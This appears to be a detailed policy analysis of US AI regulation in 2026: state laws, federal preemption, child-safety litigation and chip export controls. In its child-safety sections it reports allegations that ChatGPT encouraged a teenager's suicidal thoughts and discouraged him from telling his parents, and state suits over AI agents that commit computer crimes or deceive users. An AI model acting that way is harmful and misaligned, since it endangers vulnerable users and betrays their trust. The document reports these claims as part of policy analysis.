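Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions. Legislators had postponed its start to 30 June 2026. On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court in Denver.

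xAI brought six constitutional claims, invoking the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The company argued that the act would force it to give up objective truth-seeking and promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the act exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination."

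The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It relied on equal protection, not on either of the two grounds Trump had named in the order. The Justice Department (2026) objected both to the diversity exemption and to the duty to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups. It argued in its complaint that companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems by race or sex until outcomes matched across groups, and that this would itself be discrimination.

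The equal protection claim had a procedural advantage, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join such a case if the attorney general certifies its public importance. Colorado did not oppose the government's request to join, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day. The government would have this right in a suit over a frontier safety law only if the challenger raised an equal protection claim, which would be hard to base on rules about model weights and incident reports.

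No judge has ruled on the claims. The three sides jointly asked for a pause because Colorado's legislators might soon change the act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung barred the state from investigating or penalising any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming request for an injunction. The pause also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. xAI must file that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules.

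Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, four days later. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law drops the earlier bias audits and the diversity provision that the Justice Department had attacked, as Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reported.

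The remaining law is mostly about notice and appeal. Companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the result is unfavourable, they must explain the system's role within 30 days, and the person can correct false data and ask for human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court. But the law covers organisations of any size, including non-profits, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*.

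SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the April pause could delay its enforcement for months. For example, if the state adopts its final rules on 31 December, xAI files on 28 January and the court rules on 1 April, Colorado could act only on violations committed after 15 April.

Colorado would probably have weakened its 2024 act even without the lawsuit, so the replacement was not simply a victory for the order. Polis had signed the act with reservations and spent two years urging legislators to revise it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes a failed attempt in 2025. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said of the first that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The lawsuit probably added urgency and may have helped remove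 the diversity provision.

### Minnesota, and the frontier laws nobody has sued over

In *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues wrote that the federal intervention might encourage private challenges to other state laws. In July xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on "nudification" technology, which turns pictures of real people into realistic nude images. Fines can reach $500,000 per violation. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department filed in support of the company. That filing was hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance about laws that protect consumers.

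Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, and did not assess whether the company's free speech claim was likely to succeed. xAI appealed. The ruling was a defeat for the administration, but it is weak evidence of how courts will treat the administration's legal theories.

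Nobody appears to have challenged a frontier safety law in court by early December 2026. Only California's law had its main duties in force, and OpenAI and Anthropic would be awkward plaintiffs because they had supported the Illinois law. The task force could sue without the companies, but it would need a better argument than the one it used in Colorado.

### How advocates defended state laws

EPIC responded publicly to nearly every federal step. Butler's op-ed set out the limits of presidential power, and the group criticised the March framework on the day it appeared and filed comments with the FTC in July. In October EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay asked Colorado to strengthen its draft rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing, according to EPIC. The US Chamber of Commerce instead argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing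 the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the draft went beyond the statute, and asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules.

Broadband Breakfast's account of EPIC's campaign includes no court brief in a case about state AI laws. Agency comments are useful even when they fail to change a proposal, because they put legal objections on the record before a court considers the result. But the state attorneys general were the defendants, so they decided how to respond, and an outside group could not have forced them to fight. Minnesota opposed xAI's request and won the first round, while Colorado agreed to a pause.

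Safety groups had less to defend in court because neither case concerned catastrophic risk. Their most effective response to the order was to keep getting state laws passed, such as the Illinois act, which Pritzker signed seven months later.

### Did the order deter legislation?

States enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to a MultiState count cited by S&P Global. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press in June 2026 that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills that year than in 2025. Introductions are a weak measure because most bills die and a nervous sponsor can narrow a bill before introducing it, but they show no sign of a general retreat.

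States besides Illinois and Minnesota also enacted AI laws. Colorado passed a chatbot safety act, and Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, dismissed the federal threat, saying, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

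Colorado's law, one of those that states weakened, had been in trouble since 2024. New York's RAISE Act fits even less well with the theory that the order led states to weaken their laws. Governor Hochul signed it eight days after the order, but industry lobbyists had pushed to weaken it, and she took the replacement text from California, the state most exposed to the order. The Associated Press also found that legislators had turned to narrower bills after governors vetoed or derailed broader ones.

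Federal pressure is more likely to have stopped Utah's HB 286 than any other bill, but the White House could have sent its letter opposing that bill without the order. Axios describes the White House intervening in other Republican states to change bills it disliked. These appeals relied on party loyalty and involved no lawsuits or loss of grants, so they may have deterred more legislation than the task force did.

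The order probably strengthened such appeals by making the president's position unmistakable, but its penalties had hardly begun. Until Commerce publishes its list, states cannot know whether a new AI law would cost them broadband money.

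## Child safety as an argument and a source of allies

By the end of 2025, safety groups and legislators of both parties had come to agree more easily about harm to children than about any other part of AI policy. Two lawsuits by bereaved parents had done much to bring about this agreement.

### Garcia, Raine and the later cases

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after forming an intimate attachment to one of the chatbots. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court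 then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The settlement ended the case before a jury could decide who was responsible or an appeals court could rule on the speech question.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they call ChatGPT a defective product and accuse the company of negligence and of failing to warn users.

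Early in 2026, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI from around California, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Raines' case had apparently not reached trial by October, when the campaign group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits, which they expected to join the same proceeding.

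Legislators could act on these cases without accepting any forecast about future AI, because a particular child had died after using a particular product and the parents were willing to testify. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* cites a poll in which 90% of Americans wanted Congress to prioritize protecting children from AI over growth in the technology sector. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Transformer that the issue had brought safety into a conversation otherwise about beating China.

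The cases also concerned how companies test and release models, which safety groups want to regulate. Doug Fiefia described Adam's death to the Utah House during the debate on HB 286, his bill on frontier models and child protection. According to Utah Public Radio (2026), he said the developer had released the chatbot two weeks early to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols. No court has yet tested that allegation, but it allowed Fiefia to argue for published safety plans using the death of a 16-year-old as his example instead of a hypothetical pandemic.

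### Winning rules for chatbots

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in the Senate in October 2025. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require chatbots to tell users of all ages that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves or others, according to Hawley's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

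The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, with bereaved parents in the room. Civil liberties and privacy groups thought its language was too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The full Senate had apparently not voted on it by early December, and it will lapse in January unless Congress acts first.

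The House chose a milder approach. On 29 June it voted 267–117 for the KIDS Act, a children's online safety package that would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some of them on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Neither chamber's version had become law by early December, so child safety, the most popular cause in AI policy, had produced no federal chatbot statute.

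States moved faster than the federal government. In October 2025 California became the first state to regulate companion chatbots when it enacted SB 243, according to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner. Since January 2026, operators have had to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human, and to maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images, and must remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone an operator injures by breaking the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

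Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064, the same day. Common Sense Media had sponsored it, and the original version would have required developers to get a safety audit of their products before children used them. Newsom said the version he received was so broad that it might ban minors from using these products altogether. The appeal of child safety did not guarantee that a strict bill would become law, even in a Democratic state.

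Idaho, where Republicans control the government, enacted its own law on 31 March 2026. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) requires operators to plan for conversations about suicide and to tell minors that they are talking to AI. It bars operators from presenting a chatbot as a provider of professional mental health care. They must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a minor that it is sentient, simulating emotional dependence or role-playing a romance between an adult and a child. The act also forbids operators from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep a minor engaged.

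The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, and its enforcement is weaker than California's. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are $1,000 per violation up to $500,000 per operator, or actual damages if those are greater. The law does not cover voice assistants or chatbots that are only a feature of other software. It also exempts a model's developer from liability when another company's chatbot breaks the rules.

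Exemptions like these have made some child safety advocates suspicious of the bills themselves. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found similar chatbot bills in several states, including Idaho, and reported that a Google representative had suggested changes to Hawaii's bill at a hearing. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, NPR, 2026) also described technology companies trying to exempt some of their main products. In Colorado, Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter had died by suicide after using a chatbot, testified against a chatbot safety bill. An advocate who testified beside her called the bill "worse than doing nothing" in Slow Tech Revolution's *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*. A weak law is not obviously worse than none, but it can let legislators consider the matter settled.

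Nebraska, Oregon and Washington also enacted chatbot laws in 2026, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

### Making preemption costly

Safety groups have also used child safety to defend state laws that have little to do with children. If Congress passed a general ban on state AI regulation, it would cancel the states' chatbot laws along with their frontier laws. A senator who might be willing to override California's SB 53 would then have to explain to parents why Congress had also canceled a rule against chatbots having sexual conversations with minors. Each new chatbot law makes such a ban harder to support, especially when a Republican state passes it. Senators from Idaho and Nebraska would now be voting against their own states' laws.

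Supporters of preemption responded by promising to exempt child safety laws. Ted Cruz offered Marsha Blackburn an exemption in the failed compromise of June 2025, section 8 of Trump's order included another, and in 2026 the administration asked Congress not to preempt state laws protecting children from chatbots. House negotiators went further in the KIDS Act, which leaves out any preemption of state AI laws and sets what its supporters call a federal floor. Even so, 44 attorneys general from both parties warned that the bill could limit their power to enforce stronger protections.

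If child safety groups had believed these promises, they could have left AI safety groups to defend the frontier laws without them. In February, the White House made the promises harder to believe with its letter opposing Utah's HB 286, whose child protection rules applied to chatbots with at least a million monthly users, according to Model Republic. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking its compromise with Republican voters. Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026) reported that ParentsRISE!, which campaigns for online safety, urged Utah's leaders to pass the bill and called it "the bare minimum".

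Conservative family groups were also dissatisfied. The White House's March framework fell short of what many child safety advocates wanted. A new coalition, Alliance for a Better Future, planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on protecting children from AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*).

The promised exemptions therefore did little to separate the groups in 2026, but in Republican states, attaching child safety to a frontier bill did not protect its frontier provisions. Utah's HB 286 passed its committee unanimously, but the House majority leader then had it set aside and it never received a final vote. Narrower Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes continued to advance. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* reported that legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee had also tried to combine catastrophic risk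 with child safety, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described White House pressure on Republican AI bills in both states. Nebraska enacted a chatbot law and Tennessee one on AI and mental health, but neither enacted frontier rules.

The alliance also depends on how broad the proposed preemption is. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would set federal rules for frontier developers and preempt state laws on developing AI models for three years. Child safety advocates and most AI safety groups opposed it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects that both would support it or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the three state frontier laws. The bill would then leave child safety groups' own laws intact, and AI safety groups could accept losing the frontier laws if the federal replacement were good. But if a future bill preempted the frontier laws without replacing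 them, AI safety groups might have to fight it with far fewer allies.

### Help or distraction?

Some people concerned about catastrophic risk doubt that chatbot rules are worth their effort. A reminder every three hours that a chatbot is artificial does not stop someone from using a model to design a pathogen, and Idaho's law does not regulate how developers train or secure their models. Anton Leicht, an AI policy commentator quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, fears that a movement that takes up every popular complaint will lose its central concern, and that causes that mobilize people, such as child safety, do not necessarily make good policy. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, worries about different laws addressing different risks in different ways. He would prefer federal transparency and audit requirements that treat risks to children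 as part of a larger framework.

Alex McCoy of Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and cares most about extinction, says advocates have to "take side roads to get to the destination." The argument is that parents who have worked with safety groups on chatbots may trust them enough to listen about other risks, and that a legislator who has passed one AI law may be readier to pass another.

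ParentsRISE! is evidence for this view, since it backed a bill that dealt with catastrophic risk as well as children, though it might not have done so without the part about children. Hawley and Blumenthal are weaker evidence. They wrote the GUARD Act, which covers chatbots, and also proposed federal testing of advanced models before release. But they introduced the testing bill first, in the same week as Hawley's AI LEAD Act on product liability, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory*. A senator can clearly be concerned about both children and frontier models, but the chatbot bill did not lead to the testing bill.

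Cruz is a clear counterexample. In April 2026, he and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, proposed the CHATBOT Act, which would require companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). Less than a year earlier, Cruz had led the attempt to stop states from enforcing almost any AI law.

It is unclear whether chatbot bills draw legislators' attention away from frontier bills. California enacted SB 53 and SB 243 within about two weeks of each other, which suggests that a legislature can pass both kinds of bill. Oregon and Washington passed only chatbot laws in 2026, although Democrats govern both states and the White House had little influence there. Chatbot bills may have displaced frontier bills on their agendas, or the two states might have passed no frontier law anyway.

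The child safety cases may also create legal duties that apply more widely. If a court decides that a chatbot is a product and that its maker must design and test it with reasonable care, victims of other harms could rely on the same duty. But the Garcia settlement removed one chance of such a ruling. Liability suits are also poorly suited to catastrophes, because they usually begin after the injury, a criminal's actions may make it harder to establish who caused it, and no company could pay for millions of deaths.

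State attorneys general offer the best evidence that enforcement can spread from one risk to another. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general, all Republicans except Arizona's Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, and of collecting children's data without proper consent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also object to insufficient safety testing before releases and to "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users.

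These suits follow more from the states' earlier fight with Meta over social media than from the new chatbot laws. Idaho's attorney general is one of the eight, even though Idaho's chatbot law will not take effect until next July. Iowa's suit goes furthest beyond child safety, with a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Iowa has no frontier safety law, so a state judge may have to consider such testing under other laws, in a case largely about children.

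## National security as an argument for AI safeguards

Arguments about child safety won votes in state legislatures. In Washington, AI safety groups relied more on national security, because most Republicans already accepted it as a reason for government to control technology. They used it to argue for keeping the most advanced AI chips out of China, stopping the theft of model weights, and preventing AI-aided cyberattacks and biological attacks.

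### New wording and new substance

Federal policy on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons changed mainly in wording. Biden's executive order and the 2025 Action Plan both covered these dangers, although the plan relied on voluntary tests instead of mandatory reports. The national security argument had less effect on the protection of model weights, since the requirement that developers report how they protected them lapsed and no federal rule replaced it.

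The focus on chips changed the substance of safety proposals. Most earlier ones set rules for how American developers handle a dangerous model, while export controls limit who else can build one. A senator can therefore vote for export controls without regulating any American AI developer. But a government that steals a finished model needs far fewer chips to run it than to train its own, so chip controls lose much of their value if developers guard their model weights poorly.

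### The GAIN AI Act

The main chip bill of 2025 was the GAIN AI Act, led by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would require a Commerce Department licence to export advanced data-centre chips to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. One test for an advanced chip is a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800. Commerce calculates this score by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800.

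Before applying for a licence, a chipmaker would have to offer the same chips to American buyers by public notice and give them at least 15 business days to respond. It would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for similar chips, did not expect the export to cause one within 12 months, and was not giving foreign buyers better terms. Commerce would have to refuse any application without this certificate.

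In effect, the act would ban sales to China whenever chips were scarce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* points out that in late 2024, customers had booked Blackwell chips from Nvidia, the largest maker of advanced AI chips, about 12 months ahead. With a queue that long, Nvidia could hardly have certified that no American customer was waiting.

Banks called the measure "simply an American first amendment" on Steve Bannon's podcast, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). ARI and American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, jointly urged the Senate to keep it in the annual defence bill. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, also supported it and stood to get chips ahead of Chinese rivals. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not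 expected to make it* (2025) reported that Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it.

CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* criticises the act as protectionism that strays from national security. It also argues that the shortage the act addresses does not exist, citing Nvidia's statement that it never deprived American customers. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act Would Undermine US AI Preeminence* also opposes the act. The charge of protectionism is fair. The act would have slowed Chinese developers, which ARI wanted, but by giving American developers more chips, with no condition on how carefully they used them.

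The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its defence bill in October 2025, but the House version left it out. By then David Sacks was already urging Senate Republicans to drop it. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported that the administration feared the act would undermine a strategy of selling American chips worldwide and conflict with recent chip deals with China. In November, White House officials asked Congress to reject it. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) noted that supporters had designed the "America first" framing to appeal to the White House.

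Negotiators left the act out of the final defence bill, an outcome that TTNews' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called a major win for Nvidia. The administration later allowed Nvidia to sell Chinese buyers its H200, a chip better than any made in China. A standalone version of the act was still in the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 3150 (119th) Bill Overview*.

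### The chip measures in the 2026 defence bill

In July 2026, Senate leaders put three new chip bills into the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the next defence bill that normally has their support. ARI endorsed all three.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block an export licence for other advanced chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bill also covers remote access, where a Chinese company rents time on chips in a foreign data centre without importing any.

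Banks had changed his proposal as well as the slogan since 2025. The outright ban covers only chips a generation ahead of the H200, which Trump had agreed to sell, and negotiators shortened the ban from two years. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) could therefore present the bill as writing Trump's own restrictions into law.

To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require exported chips to have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. One option is to check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes at most 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server and so cannot be in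 mainland China.

Commerce could also choose periodic audits of the buyer's premises. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so a buyer could move evidence before the inspectors arrived. Rehman, who has no legal background, also considers the one-year deadline far too long. Both criticisms seem right, but Commerce could address both without a new law by choosing unannounced audits and acting before the deadline.

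The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make advanced chips. It would give American allies 150 days to align their export controls with those of the United States, and it would restrict sales by firms such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Negotiators replaced a proposed ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies get American permission.

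The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three bills with support from both parties. Much of the technology industry opposed them, and the administration had taken no public position, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt argued that the bills would harm the American chip industry. China's embassy condemned the bills as "arbitrary disruption" of global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

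The defence bill then stalled because Senate Democrats objected to its cost and to the war with Iran. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, so none of the measures was law.

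Scott acted shortly before a televised hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Senators questioned Huang about smuggling and his undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips. Huang said he now believed that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. Trump wrote during the hearing that the government's investigation of Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise", but that Huang should be free to continue his work if the investigation found nothing important (PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026)).

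### Mythos and the order on Fable 5

While Congress argued about Chinese access to chips, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 changed the debate about domestic safeguards. Anthropic said the model's cyber capabilities exceeded those of any earlier model. Bullock writes that the White House had spent months dismissing security concerns about AI and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state laws. After the announcement, senior officials spoke of balancing innovation with safety and considered requiring frontier models to get a licence before release, as new drugs do. In June Trump ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models for offensive cyber abilities.

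Some members of Congress also changed their positions. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited Mythos as her reason for supporting the Great American AI Act despite its limits on state law. Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department would administer much of any federal system, did not publicly make a similar change.

An OpenAI model had shown abilities similar to those of Mythos, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and companies share reports of cyber threats and the patches for them.

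The government took its most forceful step on 12 June, when the administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An online service used by millions cannot easily check each user's nationality, so in practice Anthropic had to withdraw public access altogether.

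The administration's order in effect created a licensing system for a frontier model, which no safety group had obtained from Congress. Bullock does not judge whether the order was wise, because people disagreed about how serious the underlying vulnerability was. He objects that officials seemed surprised and improvised with powers written for other purposes, without giving the company due process. The restriction kept the Fable line off the market only briefly. By mid-November the independent tester Artificial Analysis was ranking a later public version, Claude Fable 5.2, above every rival.

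### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

Trump did not settle on a position that autumn. On 14 September, five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner.

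In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

These statements are easier to reconcile if Trump distinguishes between action by his own security officials and general rules for companies. He had allowed the Fable 5 order and put an intelligence chief in charge of the task force, while explicitly rejecting regulation. If so, safety groups had persuaded him of little that he would not have accepted from his own advisers. But he may have been responding to different audiences, and a few remarks are weak evidence of a policy.

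### How much was due to advocacy?

The White House turned towards testing mainly because of what the models could do. Safety groups had used security arguments since the start of 2025 and had won a voluntary testing body, but talk of licensing began only after Mythos. Cyber capabilities may have been especially persuasive because officials can watch a model break into real software. Developers had also disclosed that their models could help with biological weapons, but nobody can safely demonstrate that in the same way, and the disclosures produced no comparable change.

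Advocates may still have affected how the government responded. ARI and others had defended the AI Safety Institute when Trump's officials could have closed it, so its successor, CAISI, had staff and agreements with developers when Mythos arrived. Even so, the government was unready for Fable 5.

The chip bills have a different history. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March, a month before the Mythos announcement, and the White House still had not taken a public position on the bills three months after the announcement. Republicans and Democrats who feared China's military had led the effort from the start. ARI gave them organised support, but so did large chip buyers in 2025, and the smuggling revelations probably helped more than either in the final weeks. If the measures become law, ARI can reasonably claim some credit, but its contribution is hard to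 separate from the others.

### Racing, secrecy and discretion

Safety groups that argue from national security risk strengthening the belief that the United States must beat China to advanced AI. At the Nvidia hearing, Scott said, "Losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). ARI's president, Brad Carson, defended the three chip bills as a way to stop foreign rivals from outpacing American innovation (Rocco, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*). A politician who accepts this reasoning can object that audits, delays or a pause might slow American developers. Trump's condition on guardrails follows the same reasoning.

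Warren's position suggests that limiting AI development and keeping American AI from China's military can be separate goals. She told the hearing that she wanted to rein in unlimited AI development, and separately that Americans of every view opposed letting China's military use American AI. She can support chip controls because of China and still want limits on AI development. Scott's endorsement of the chip measures, however, did not commit him to such limits, and a coalition that agrees only on China may not support them.

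A more ambitious reply is that a lead over China makes caution possible. If Chinese developers are a year behind, American companies could spend some months on safety without being overtaken, and Washington could negotiate from strength. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument about talks with China in May, and expected the talks to cover ways of keeping the most powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups.

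Beijing agreed to a dialogue that month, so chip controls don't make talks impossible. But Bessent had an obvious interest in crediting American strength, and China's later attack on the chip bills shows that controls also cause friction. A longer lead would improve safety only if someone used it for that purpose. The chip measures don't require this of American developers, who would still compete with each other even if China fell far behind.

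Security policy also tends to be secret. Outsiders could not establish how dangerous the vulnerability was, so they could not check the Fable 5 decision the way the Midas Project had checked the company's conduct against OpenAI's published framework. Some secrecy is necessary, since a public description of an unpatched flaw could help attackers. But a law can provide for both secrecy and disclosure, as California's does.

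The worry about executive discretion applies more to the restriction of Fable 5 than to the chip bills. Officials restricted the model under broad existing powers, and could presumably restrict another for worse reasons. The AI OVERWATCH Act would reduce the president's discretion by taking away some decisions on chip sales and giving Congress a chance to block others. The Chip Security Act would leave more discretion to the executive branch, because the Commerce Department would choose how to track the chips.

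Bullock accepts that the federal government must handle the gravest risks, since no state has comparable expertise or authority over national security. He wants Congress to build that expertise before an emergency and to give officials defined powers with proper procedures. This answers the objection to improvised orders, because a statute can limit what an agency may do to a developer. It answers the objection about racing less well, because the agency's leaders could still put speed first.

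## Alliances with the populist right

The Republicans whom safety groups reached with national security arguments mostly wanted American AI companies to beat Chinese ones. The populist right distrusts the American companies too. Its leaders helped stop the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. In May 2026, more than 60 allies of President Trump asked him to require government approval of dangerous models before release, which no state law does.

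### Why they turned against AI companies

Some conservatives' quarrel with the technology industry predates modern AI. Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader who helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, now chairs the campaign group Humans First. In a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said the billionaires who want freedom to develop dangerous AI were the same people who had "deplatformed President Trump" and silenced doubts about COVID. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) reports that she also cited the harm done by unregulated social media as a reason for getting involved.

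Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, talks more about jobs. In Mitchell's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (2026), he argued that Trump was losing young voters partly because they feared AI would take entry-level office and technology jobs.

Concern for children often comes with a defence of states' rights. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the moratorium would have undone a child protection law her legislature had just passed. Texas legislators meet in regular session only every other year, so they could not have responded until 2027. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the budget bill in the House without knowing it contained the moratorium, called the provision a violation of state rights.

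Some conservatives also object to AI on religious grounds. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that favours caution, describes this objection as the belief that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Bannon's podcast, considers the attempt to build something greater than the human mind blasphemous. But a group of conservative ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted AI development to accelerate "responsibly", not to slow down.

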